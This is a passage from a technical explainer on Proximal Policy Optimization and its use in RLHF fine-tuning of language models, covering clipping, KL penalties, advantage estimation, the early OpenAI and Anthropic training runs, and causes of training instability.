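| Objective | Average score |
|---|---|
| No clipping or penalty | −0.39 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL, best of three targets | 0.74 |
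| Fixed KL, best of four coefficients | 0.72 |

The unrestricted surrogate scored worse on average than random behaviour, mainly because of a very low score on one task. This is good evidence that repeated passes over a batch need some restraint. The evidence that clipping is the best restraint is much weaker. Clipping scored 0.08 higher than the adaptive penalty, which is less than the difference between clipping at 0.2 and at 0.3, and the paper gives no error bars for these scores.

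On 49 Atari games, the researchers compared PPO with A2C and with ACER, an actor-critic method that also reuses old experience from a replay buffer. They counted the games on which each method did best, averaged over three runs:

| Measure | A2C | ACER | PPO | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward over all of training | 1 | 18 | 30 | 0 |
| Average reward over the last 100 episodes | 1 | 28 | 19 | 1 |

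PPO learned fastest on most games, but ACER more often finished with the best policy. PPO's advantage over A2C was clearer, with a higher final score on 40 games and a lower one on eight. On Enduro, where A3C had failed, PPO scored 758 while A2C and ACER both scored zero. PPO was also much simpler than ACER.

### Does clipping keep the policy close?

The ratio can still move outside the clipping range, because clipping only removes the incentive to push it further out. In tests by Wang and colleagues with ε = 0.2, the largest ratios exceeded 4 on every task, and on three tasks over 30% of ratios were outside the range. A clipped sample contributes no gradient, but updates driven by other samples still change its probability. The researchers found that for 25% to 45% of samples, depending on the task, the overall gradient would push a clipped ratio further out. Momentum in the optimiser, which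 carries earlier gradients forward, can also have this effect.

Clipping does not guarantee that the ratio between the new and old policies' action probabilities stays within the clipping range. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (Sun, Kurin and colleagues, 2022) reports ratios from about 0.007 to 4.48 on a simulated four-legged robot, despite a nominal range of 0.9 to 1.1. The ratios kept growing with more passes over the data. The paper's alternative drops clipping, measures the ratios' average distance from 1 after each pass, and moves to a new batch when that distance exceeds a threshold. It outperformed PPO on many control tasks.

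Even a ratio inside the range doesn't guarantee a small change in the policy. Suppose three actions have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the policy samples the first. If the probabilities change to 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the sampled action's ratio is still 1, but the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one is infinite. *Simple Policy Optimization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is an extreme case involving a single sample. Averaged over the old policy's actions, |ρ − 1| equals twice the total variation, so keeping every ratio within 0.2 of 1 would limit the average total variation to 0.1, but in practice PPO doesn't keep every ratio in that range.

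Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* that PPO's clipped objective fits a framework called mirror learning, which gives a theoretical guarantee of steady improvement but assumes that each update is solved exactly. They also note that in practice a policy can step arbitrarily far past the clipping boundary with no gradient to bring it back.

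### How much of PPO's success is due to clipping?

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine features in the standard PPO code that its paper barely described or left out. They include rescaling rewards, a particular way of setting the initial weights, gradually lowering the learning rate, and clipping the critic's loss. The researchers trained PPO and TRPO with and without such features, and also trained a version of PPO with the features but no clipping. Higher scores are better:

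| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, standard code | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO, without the extra features | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO, without the extra features | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO, with the extra features | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO features, no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

The extra features generally mattered more than the choice between PPO and TRPO. They raised PPO's score by 17% to 20% and TRPO's by 9% to 76%. TRPO with these features beat PPO on Humanoid and came close to it on Hopper. PPO without clipping matched standard PPO on Humanoid but scored well below it on Walker2d.

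Wang and colleagues got the opposite result. When they removed clipping, or widened the range to ε = 0.6, performance failed on all their tasks and fluctuated wildly. The learning rate may explain the disagreement. Engstrom and colleagues tuned the unclipped version separately, and its best policy learning rates were roughly five to eight times lower than standard PPO's. Smaller steps also keep the policy close to the old one. Clipping is therefore probably one of several ways to limit the updates, and removing it without adding another causes the failure.

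This also fits what Engstrom and colleagues found when they measured the policies on Humanoid. The largest probability ratios repeatedly exceeded the clipping limit, but the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed within the limit they had used for TRPO. The whole training setup, including the learning rate, restrained the updates.

### Rare and common tokens

These experiments used robots and games. In a language model, most tokens are very unlikely at any given point, and limiting the probability ratio affects unlikely and likely tokens very differently. With ε = 0.2, the objective stops rewarding increases in a token's probability from 0.01 once it reaches 0.012. For a token with probability 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08, so it never applies because a probability can't exceed 1.

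*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, attributes a loss of variety in responses during training to this asymmetry. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a verifiable reward, using GRPO, a critic-free method that keeps PPO's clipping. Entropy fell quickly, and for some prompts the sampled responses became nearly identical. The tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. *DLER* (2025) later reported similarly that clipped tokens tended to be improbable and to occur where the model was uncertain about the next token.

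DAPO's remedy, called Clip-Higher, raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. Reducing the lower limit too would let the policy push unlikely tokens towards zero faster, which would reduce variety again. With the higher upper limit, a token at 0.01 can rise to 0.0128 instead of 0.012, a small difference that compounds over many batches. If a token rose by the maximum with every batch, it would get from 0.01 to 0.5 in 16 batches instead of 22.

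Clip-Higher raised entropy in DAPO's runs but improved accuracy only modestly, from 36% to 38% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The full set of changes raised the score from 30% to 50%, so most of the gain came from the other changes. Higher entropy is also not always a sign of useful exploration. *POPE* (2026) suggests that on hard problems, where correct responses are rare, a few updates can't make the whole correct response likely and instead shift probability from tokens that had high probability to words such as "Wait", after which many continuations are possible. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training runs, reports that Clip-Higher delayed entropy collapse but did not prevent it on its own.

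A more basic objection is that the ratio is the wrong quantity to limit. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that clipping is too strict with rare tokens and too lenient with common ones. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) gives an example of each:

| Change in a token's probability | Ratio | Probability moved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 to 0.001 | 100 | 0.00099 |
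| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

The first change hardly alters the policy but is far outside PPO's range, while the second is inside the range even though it raises the chance of writing some other token from 1% to 20%.

A method called DPPO therefore replaces the ratio test with an estimate of the divergence between the old and new distributions over next tokens. It blocks a sample's gradient only when the divergence is above a threshold and the update would increase it. Comparing the full distributions would take a lot of computing resources with a large vocabulary, so DPPO uses only the sampled token or the few most likely tokens. *BandPO* (2026) keeps clipping but sets each token's limits according to its probability.

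### Objectives without clipping

Another approach replaces the flat part of PPO's objective with a slope that leads back towards the old policy. Xie and colleagues proposed this for games and robots, and Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, adapted it to language models as CFPO. For each token it maximises

ρA − ( |A| / 2ε ) (ρ − 1)²

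The second term is a penalty that grows with the square of the ratio's distance from 1. The objective peaks at ρ = 1 + ε for a positive advantage and at ρ = 1 − ε for a negative one. The table gives the slope of each objective with respect to the ratio for the same four cases. The update raises the ratio when the slope is positive and lowers it when the slope is negative.

| Advantage | Ratio | PPO | CFPO |
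|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| +1 | 0.5 | +1 | +3.5 |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1 | −3.5 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | +1.5 |

Where PPO's gradient vanishes, CFPO's gradient pulls the ratio back towards the range. CFPO also corrects moves in the wrong direction more strongly than PPO does. But it still uses ratios, so it doesn't fix the imbalance between rare and common tokens. For a good token with probability 0.01, the objective still peaks when that probability reaches 0.012.

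Çağatan and colleagues first compared CFPO with GRPO on mathematics problems, using models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. GRPO became unstable at around eight passes over each batch and collapsed in most configurations at 16. CFPO tolerated more passes, though two of the three base models still broke down at 16. Final accuracy was similar on most tests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, CFPO did worse with two of the models, which more often left answers unfinished or wrote them in the wrong language.

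They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model against a learned reward model, with RLOO, another critic-free method, as the comparison. These are the results with a KL penalty:

| Measure | Before RL | RLOO with clipping | CFPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate | 3.5 | 18.2 | 17.1 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.3 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 59.6 | 47.0 | 55.6 |
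| Average of six general benchmarks | 0.603 | 0.531 | 0.577 |

The clipped version won comparisons partly by writing longer answers, and it lost more of the model's earlier abilities. CFPO had nearly the same raw win rate, with less added length and less loss of ability. However, the researchers used default settings throughout, and CFPO changes the policy more slowly at those settings. A lower learning rate or a stronger KL penalty might have given the clipped version some of the same benefits. The researchers also lacked the computing power to test larger models, where they say CFPO's slower updates might become a disadvantage.

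## How is a language model fine-tuned with PPO, step by step?

PPO fine-tuning repeats a cycle in which the policy generates a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and a few gradient steps raise the probability of tokens that turned out better than expected. OpenAI developed this procedure for language models in three projects between 2019 and 2022.

### Four models at once

| Model | Output | Starting weights | Does PPO train it? |
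|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Probabilities for the next token | Supervised model | Yes |
| Critic | Predicted future reward at every token | Usually the reward model | Yes |
| Reference model | Probabilities for the next token | Supervised model | No |
| Reward model | One score per response | Supervised model, then trained on comparisons | No |

PPO's probability ratio needs only the probabilities that the old policy gave to the tokens it sampled. The code saves these during sampling, so it doesn't need to keep the old policy as a fifth model.

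With 16-bit weights, a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 GB of memory. Lambert estimates in *Lecture 4* that four such models take about 56 GB before training begins. The Adam optimiser then keeps two running averages for every trained parameter. In 32-bit format, these take another 56 GB for the policy and 56 GB for the critic, and gradients need additional memory. An Nvidia A100, a common training GPU, has at most 80 GB.

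The reward model and critic can be smaller than the policy. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI used a reward model and critic with 6 billion parameters each, even for its 175-billion-parameter policy. This reduces the total size of the weights from about 1,400 GB to 724 GB. OpenAI also chose the smaller size because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, which made it a worse starting point for the critic.

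Models can also share weights. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, loaded only the supervised model in full. They stored the other three as output layers and LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a shared network. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *OpenRLHF*, warn that such savings can reduce performance. Their framework instead spreads the four models over different GPUs. For a 70-billion-parameter policy, they used 32 GPUs, with four for each model and 16 for extra copies of the policy that only generated text.

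Generation needs so much hardware because a model produces a response one token at a time, whereas it can process a finished response in a single pass. When Hu and colleagues profiled a 7-billion-parameter model, generation took about 80% of the training time, or 56% with specialised generation software. With that software, a batch of 1,024 prompts took nearly eight minutes on 16 GPUs. For a 70-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs, the same number of prompts took 75 minutes.

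### The training loop

In outline, the algorithm is:

```
policy    = copy of the supervised model
reference = frozen copy of the supervised model
critic    = copy of the reward model, with an output at every token

repeat:
    # 1. Sample
    prompts   = random batch of prompts
    responses = policy.generate(prompts)

    # 2. Compute these once and store them
    old_logp = log-probability of each token under policy
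    ref_logp = log-probability of each token under reference
    value    = critic's prediction before each token
    score    = reward model's score for each finished response

    # 3. Turn scores into token rewards
    reward       = -beta * (old_logp - ref_logp)
    reward[last] = reward[last] + score

    # 4. Estimate advantages
    advantage = GAE(reward, value)
    target    = advantage + value

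    # 5. Update
    for each pass through the batch:
        for each minibatch:
            ratio       = exp(new_logp - old_logp)
            policy_loss = -mean(min(ratio * advantage,
                            clip(ratio, 1-eps, 1+eps) * advantage))
            critic_loss = mean((new_value - target)^2)
            update policy and critic
```

The prompts need no written answers or human labels, because the reward model scores the responses. In step 5, the code recomputes only the current policy's log-probabilities and the critic's predictions. Everything from steps 2 to 4 stays fixed until the next batch.

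InstructGPT's training made one pass through each batch of 512 responses in minibatches of 64. This gives eight updates per batch, far fewer than the 320 that PPO's inventors used for robots. The whole run sampled 256,000 responses, or about 500 batches.

Lambert warns that the hardest bugs are those that let the run continue. For example, responses in a batch have different lengths, so the code pads the shorter ones. If it adds the score at the end of the padding instead of at the last generated token, training continues but the model learns the wrong thing.

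### From one score to an advantage for every token

Step 3 charges each token for its share of the KL penalty and adds the reward model's score to the last token. Suppose that a response has three tokens and a score of 1.0, with β = 0.1. The logarithms of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.5. The token rewards are then

r₁ = −0.1 × 0.2 = −0.02

r₂ = −0.1 × (−0.1) = 0.01

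r₃ = −0.1 × 0.5 + 1.0 = 0.95

The second token receives a small bonus because the policy assigns it a lower probability than the reference model does. The penalty on a single token can be negative, as it is here, but its average over the policy's own responses is never negative.

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) starts with the one-step error of the critic:

δ_t = r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

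This measures how much the outlook improved when the policy wrote token t. After the last token there is no next state, so V(s_{t+1}) is zero. The advantage adds up the current error and all later ones, with a weight that shrinks by a factor of γλ at each step:

A_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

The code computes this backwards, using A_t = δ_t + γλ A_{t+1}. Suppose that the critic's values before the three tokens are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, with γ = 1 and λ = 0.95:

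| Token | Reward | V(s) | δ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.95 − 0.8 = 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.01 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.21 | 0.21 + 0.95 × 0.15 = 0.353 |
| 1 | −0.02 | 0.5 | −0.02 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.08 | 0.08 + 0.95 × 0.353 = 0.415 |

The update makes all three tokens more likely and weights the first most heavily. Adding each advantage to the critic's value gives the critic's new targets: 0.915, 0.953 and 0.95. The critic's predictions were all too low, so training raises them.

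The parameter λ sets how much the advantage estimate relies on the critic, much as the number of steps does in A3C. With λ = 0, the advantages are the δ column. With λ = 1, the critic's intermediate values cancel, and each token's advantage is the total reward from that token onward minus the critic's value at that token. For the first token, that is 0.94 − 0.5 = 0.44.

With the value 0.95, the error at the last token affects the first token less in longer responses. Its weight is 0.95⁴⁷, or about 9%, in a 48-token summary and 0.6% in a 100-token answer. In longer answers, an early token gets almost all its credit through the critic's predictions at nearby tokens, so a poor critic does more damage.

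### Clipping and the KL penalty

Clipping and the KL penalty both limit how far the policy moves, but from different starting points. Clipping compares the policy with the version that sampled the current batch, so the starting point changes with every batch. The KL penalty compares it with the reference model, which usually stays the same for the whole run.

Suppose the policy gave the first token in the example a probability of 0.30. A log-ratio of 0.2 means that the reference model assigned it 0.246. With ε = 0.2, clipping removes the incentive to raise the probability above 0.36 during this batch. If the probability reaches 0.36, the limit for the next batch is 0.43, and after five such batches the probability is 0.75. Clipping therefore slows the policy's drift from the reference model but doesn't limit the total drift. The KL penalty grows with the total drift, and with β = 0.1 it rises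 from 0.02 at a probability of 0.30 to 0.11 at 0.75.

The KL penalty can't replace clipping either. The code computes the penalties once per batch, so they don't change as repeated updates move the policy away from the version that sampled the batch.

Both comparisons also have an adaptive version. The adaptive penalty in the original PPO paper, an alternative to clipping, measures the distance from the sampling policy. Ziegler and colleagues instead adjusted β to hold the policy at a target distance from the reference model, because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at very different distances. After each batch they set

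β ← β (1 + 0.1e), where e = (KL − target) / target, limited to ±0.2

so β changed by at most 2% at a time. The target was 10 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) for positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description.

### Should the KL term go in the reward or the loss?

The loop above subtracts the KL term from the reward, so the term enters the advantage calculation and the critic must learn to predict it. The alternative is to compute advantages from the score alone and add the KL term directly to the loss. The critic-free method GRPO popularised this approach.

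The two placements train the policy differently, even with the same estimate of the KL divergence. Two estimates are common. With q = π_ref / π for a sampled token, they are

K1 = −log q

K3 = q − 1 − log q

K1 is the log-ratio used above. K3 has the same average, because q averages 1 over the policy's samples. K3 is never negative and usually varies less than K1. For the three tokens in the example, K1 is 0.2, −0.1 and 0.5, while K3 is 0.019, 0.005 and 0.107.

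A correct average doesn't guarantee a correct gradient. Changing the policy changes both the estimate for a given response and how often the policy writes that response, so the full gradient has two terms:

∇E[K] = E[∇K] + E[K ∇log π(y | x)]

If K is in the loss, backpropagation computes only the first term of the gradient because it can't pass through the sampling. If K is in the reward, the code treats it as a fixed number, so only the second term remains. For K1, the first term averages zero, so putting K1 in the reward gives the full gradient of the penalty on average, while putting it in the loss gives an average gradient of zero.

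The two-response policy from the first section illustrates all four cases. Suppose the policy now gives A a probability of 0.8, while the reference model gives it 0.5. The correct gradient of the KL divergence is 0.222. Training moves against this gradient, so a positive value moves the policy back towards the reference model. The last column gives results from *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), which tested the same four cases on language models.

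| Estimate and placement | Average gradient | Effect in the example | Training of language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in reward | 0.222 | Correct pull | Stable |
| K1 in loss | 0 | No pull, only noise | Unstable in some runs |
| K3 in reward | −0.078 | Pushes further away | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in loss | 0.300 | Pulls back, with the wrong strength | Stable |

K3 in the reward fails here because it most heavily penalizes responses that the policy has made rare. The penalty is 0.58 for B and 0.10 for A, so training makes B even rarer. K3 in the loss is also wrong, but its gradient is that of another sensible penalty, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is the divergence with the two models' roles swapped. In longer responses, this holds for each token.

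Shah and colleagues trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and compared the two stable options on other tests. K1 in the reward did better than K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. Adding K3 to both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient, also did better than K3 in the loss alone.

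These results favour the placement that early RLHF used. However, the experiments used verifiable rewards and a critic-free method, not PPO with a learned reward. A smaller β generally gave higher scores, and on a code-reasoning task the best run had no KL penalty at all. A verifiable reward stays accurate however far the policy moves, so the penalty is less necessary. The gradient of K1 is exact only for the first update on each batch, because later updates use samples from a slightly older policy, though one run with four updates per batch remained stable.

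### The runs that established the method

| | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy parameters | 774 million | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion |
| Critic | Shares weights with policy | Separate, same size as policy | Separate, 6 billion |
| β | 0.03, 0.1 or adaptive | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Responses sampled | 2 million | 1 million | 256,000 |
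| Passes per batch | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The values of β aren't directly comparable because the projects scaled their scores differently, and multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on two writing tasks and two summarisation tasks. On the writing tasks, 5,000 comparisons were enough to train a policy whose text people preferred to the original model's 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% of the time for vivid description.

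In summarisation with 60,000 labels, people preferred the policy's summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written ones 96% of the time. But the policy had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Copying did make the summaries accurate. The researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a supervised model. They had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and checking for copied text is a quick way to judge accuracy. Taking the source's first three sentences did slightly better with the same labellers.

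Ziegler and colleagues collected labels while the policy trained, and they retrained the reward model 19 times. This made it hard to catch poor labelling before it affected the run. The sign error described earlier was not caught in time either. It reversed both the reward and the KL penalty, so the policy kept writing fluent text instead of gibberish. The researchers suggested letting any labeller halt a bad run, much like the cord that stops a Toyota production line.

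Stiennon and colleagues changed the data collection. They gathered comparisons in large batches between training runs, trained labellers closely and checked their work. Labellers then agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The researchers also gave the critic its own network, because updates to a shared network could damage the policy early in training.

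The policies no longer relied on copying. Labellers gave summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter policy the top overall mark 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model and 23% for the human-written summaries. Part of the gain came from the policies writing longer summaries. After adjusting for length, people still preferred the larger policy's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. The policies had trained only on Reddit posts, but they summarised news articles nearly as well as a model trained on news.

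InstructGPT applied the method to a wide range of requests from OpenAI's customers. Labellers preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. Much of this gain came from supervised training, which GPT-3 lacked. Labellers also preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model 73% of the time, which is a better test of the reinforcement learning step.

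PPO also made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI reduced the damage by adding a pretraining term to the objective:

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ] + c × E[ log π(z) ]

Here z is text from GPT-3's original training data and c is 27.8. The extra term rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text well. It restored most of the lost performance and barely changed labellers' preferences. Raising β instead reduced the reward substantially and never fully restored performance on the two reading tests OpenAI used. The KL penalty only covers responses to the training prompts, so it offers less protection for abilities those prompts don't require. Training the largest model this way took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

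In the same year, Anthropic used PPO to train dialogue models of up to 52 billion parameters, as described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022). Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and updated the reward model and policy roughly every week with comparisons of the latest models' answers. This kept the reward model's data close to the policy's current answers without the constant retraining that Ziegler and colleagues had found hard to control. After PPO, small models scored lower on standard language tests, as InstructGPT had, but the largest models scored as well as before or better.

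## Why does PPO training of language models become unstable?

In PPO training, the policy generates the responses that it and the critic then train on, so one bad update produces worse data for the next. Some runs fail because the policy exploits mistakes in the reward model. Others fail even when every reward is correct, because noisy advantage estimates push the policy in the wrong direction or repeated updates push it too far.

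### A critic that starts out wrong

Developers usually copy the critic's starting weights from the reward model, which learned only to score finished responses. Its loss applies at the end-of-text token, so its outputs at earlier tokens mean very little. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, show what a 1-billion-parameter reward model outputs at each token of a summary that ends "leave me alone?":

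| Token just written | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| me | −3.93 | |
| alone | −1.83 | +2.10 |
| ? | 0.24 | +2.07 |
| end of text | 0.65 | +0.41 |

A critic copied from this reward model would start with these outputs as its value predictions. Apart from the KL penalty, the changes in the last column would then be the one-step errors δ that make up the advantages. The word "alone" would be credited with 2.10 points, although the reward model was never trained to score incomplete summaries.

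Explained variance measures how good the critic's predictions are:

explained variance = 1 − Var(R − V) / Var(R)

where R is the total reward that followed and V is the prediction. Suppose four responses earn 1, 1, 0 and 0. A critic that predicts 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 has an explained variance of 0.6. If it predicts 0.5 every time, the result is 0, and if it predicts 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the result is −1. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, prove that with a single reward at the end and λ = 1, a critic with negative explained variance makes the advantages noisier than a constant baseline would.

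When Pan and colleagues trained a model with PPO on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the critic predicted returns less accurately than a constant would for about the first 150 steps. During that period, gradients were unusually large and the success rate stayed low. To test whether the critic was the cause, they added random noise to a fully trained critic in another game, FrozenLake. Performance fell as they added more noise, and eventually collapsed.

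The usual remedy is to train the critic alone before the policy starts to change. Pan and colleagues did this for 200 steps, which made learning faster and steadier in both games. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) reports that it also helped in preference training with a 7-billion-parameter dialogue model. The critic's starting weights mattered less. A critic copied from the supervised model, with a new output layer, eventually gave similar results to one copied from the reward model.

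Experiments support training the critic first, but the length of this phase is mostly a matter of convention. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) updates only the critic for the first 30 steps, while *T1* (2026), on training agents for long tasks, describes running a full preliminary epoch and keeping only the critic.

Even a good critic learns from noisy targets. Its expected squared error on a prompt is

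E[(V − R)²] = (V − E[R])² + Var(R)

As the critic's predictions improve, more of its remaining loss comes from variation in the rewards, so the prompts with the most variable rewards dominate its updates. In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) divide each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its rewards. On a coding task, none of three runs with their full method collapsed, while two of three runs without their changes to critic training did. However, they sampled 32 responses per prompt to estimate the standard deviation. Preference training with PPO often samples only one, so it would need another way to estimate the noise.

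### Rewards whose scale shifts

The Bradley-Terry loss only compares responses to the same prompt, so the reward model's scores for different prompts may not be on the same scale. Kutalev and Markoff point out that a very good response to one prompt could score 1 while a mediocre response to another scores 100. The average score also changes as the policy improves. Larger scores increase the advantages and the critic's errors, and make the KL penalty relatively weaker. The critic's loss and the size of the gradients then jump in the training logs.

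Developers rescale either the rewards or the advantages. Reward normalisation subtracts the mean of recent scores and divides by their standard deviation. Advantage normalisation, also known as whitening, does the same to the advantages in each batch:

A ← (A − mean(A)) / SD(A)

The two experiments on preference training gave conflicting results on whether it is better to normalise rewards or advantages. Zheng and colleagues recommend normalising and clipping rewards. This steadied training, although the policy kept drifting and would probably have collapsed in a longer run. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation without subtracting the mean or clipping made no clear difference. Kutalev and Markoff tried normalising rewards with a moving average, but training often diverged suddenly. They got much better results by normalising advantages.

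Advantage normalisation causes a different problem late in training. Once the scores stop rising, most of the remaining differences between advantages are noise. Normalisation scales them up to the size of the useful differences earlier in the run, so the gradient stays just as large but points in random directions. Kutalev and Markoff saw their model slowly deteriorate at this stage and recommend stopping early or lowering the learning rate.

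Huang and colleagues tested reward whitening on summarisation, dividing the rewards by their standard deviation but keeping their mean. Whitening made the summaries shorter, and GPT-3.5, which acted as judge, preferred them less often. Among summaries of similar length, those produced with and without whitening did about equally well, so whitening seems to have changed length more than quality.

Reward scaling may help mainly when the critic is poorly trained. In control tasks, *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) found that reward scaling improved a simple policy-gradient method when the critic had 1 or 10 updates per batch, but had no significant effect with 100. *Magistral* (2025), which trained a reasoning model with GRPO, a method that has no critic, found no significant difference between normalising advantages within each minibatch, normalising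 them within each prompt's responses, and not normalising them. Advantage normalisation is still standard. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that the PPO code in TRL, a widely used training library, includes it and describes it as important.

### Small batches and too many updates

A batch gives a noisy estimate of the gradient. Quadrupling the number of independent responses halves the noise, but repeated updates on one batch fit the policy more closely to the same noise. Signs of this overfitting are a growing fraction of clipped tokens, rising KL divergence from the policy that sampled the batch, and sudden changes in entropy.

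In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) encountered this instability when training a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics. When they made 2 to 16 updates on each batch of 256 to 1,024 responses, entropy either collapsed towards zero or kept rising. They then made a single update per batch, averaged over all 1,024 responses, and training remained stable for hundreds of steps. This changed both the number of updates and the number of responses used for each update, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

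*Magistral* reports the effects of batch size and the number of updates per batch separately for GRPO. With one update per batch, batch size made little difference to a 3-billion-parameter model. With the batch size fixed at 8,192 responses, splitting each batch into more than two minibatches reduced performance. In preference training, Xu and colleagues found in an ablation that larger batches helped PPO.

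Training can also work with more than one update per batch. InstructGPT used eight, and Huang and colleagues successfully trained their larger summarisation models with four. Those summaries had at most 53 tokens, while Li and colleagues allowed responses of more than 5,000.

The critic may also need more updates than the policy. Zhou and colleagues updated the policy once per batch and the critic four times, once on each of four minibatches. They also limited the size of each critic gradient, so an extreme response could distort the scaling of only its own minibatch. But smaller minibatches average out less noise, and without the noise correction described above, splitting the batch into four turned a temporary drop in performance into a lasting collapse.

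The variety of prompts in a batch matters as well as the batch's size. *Turn-PPO* (2025) notes that PPO doesn't need several responses to the same prompt, so it can cover more prompts than GRPO with the same number of rollouts. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) describes a more traditional safeguard, which is to stop updating on a batch when the KL divergence gets too high.

### Loss of entropy

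Some loss of entropy is expected, because training is supposed to make good responses more likely than bad ones. It becomes a problem when the policy settles on one kind of response too early. For the policy with two possible responses in the first section, the gradient of the expected reward is

π(A) π(B) (r_A − r_B)

If response B scores one point higher than response A, the gradient's size is 0.25 when the two are equally likely, but only about 0.01 when A has probability 0.99. The policy then learns about 25 times more slowly that B is better. A sample of eight responses also includes a B only 8% of the time, so an early mistaken preference for A can become almost permanent.

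In the logs, entropy falls towards zero and responses to the same prompt become nearly identical. Steadily rising entropy is also a failure, because the policy's choices become increasingly random.

An entropy bonus was a fragile remedy in Zheng and colleagues' experiments. They had to limit the size of the bonus, and a 10% change in that limit was enough to make training collapse. Even when the bonus worked, it had no clear advantage over a KL penalty, so they recommend the penalty. Making fewer updates per batch helped Li and colleagues. Raising PPO's upper clipping limit may also help, but the evidence comes mainly from mathematics with verifiable rewards.

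### Truncated responses

Training code sets a maximum length and cuts off any response that reaches it. A reward model trained on finished responses can't reliably score one that stops mid-sentence. Lambert warns that regular truncation leads to unpredictable scores and recommends penalizing truncated responses instead.

Huang and colleagues gave every summary without an end-of-text token a fixed score of −1. This encourages the policy to finish in time only if finished summaries usually score higher than −1. In two of their examples, a reward model gave finished summaries from a supervised model −3.4 and −4.0, so an unfinished summary would have scored higher.

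They also found a common cause of responses that never end. Many developers use the same token for end-of-text and for padding. During supervised training, the code then treats the end-of-text token as padding and ignores it, so the model doesn't learn to stop. Using a separate padding token fixes this.

Leaving truncated responses out of training can make the problem worse. Suppose one policy finishes 90% of its responses, with an average reward of 0.5 on those, and another finishes 20%, with an average of 0.8. If unfinished responses receive zero reward, the first policy averages 0.45 overall and the second 0.16. Training that ignores truncated responses favours the second policy because only finished responses count.

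Zhou and colleagues observed this instability in a 9-billion-parameter model that wrote code. When they removed truncated responses from both the policy's and the critic's training, rewards for finished responses rose, but the share of truncated responses approached 100%. They got better results by removing truncated responses only from the policy's training. If half the responses finish with an average reward of 0.8 and the rest earn nothing, a critic trained on all of them predicts 0.4. Finished responses then have an average advantage of +0.4, so finishing becomes more likely. A critic trained only on finished responses predicts 0.8, so their average advantage is zero and the policy loses that incentive to finish.

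With this change alone, the coding run still had a spike in truncation and a drop in reward, and a run on mathematics collapsed.

### Pattern collapse and PPO-max

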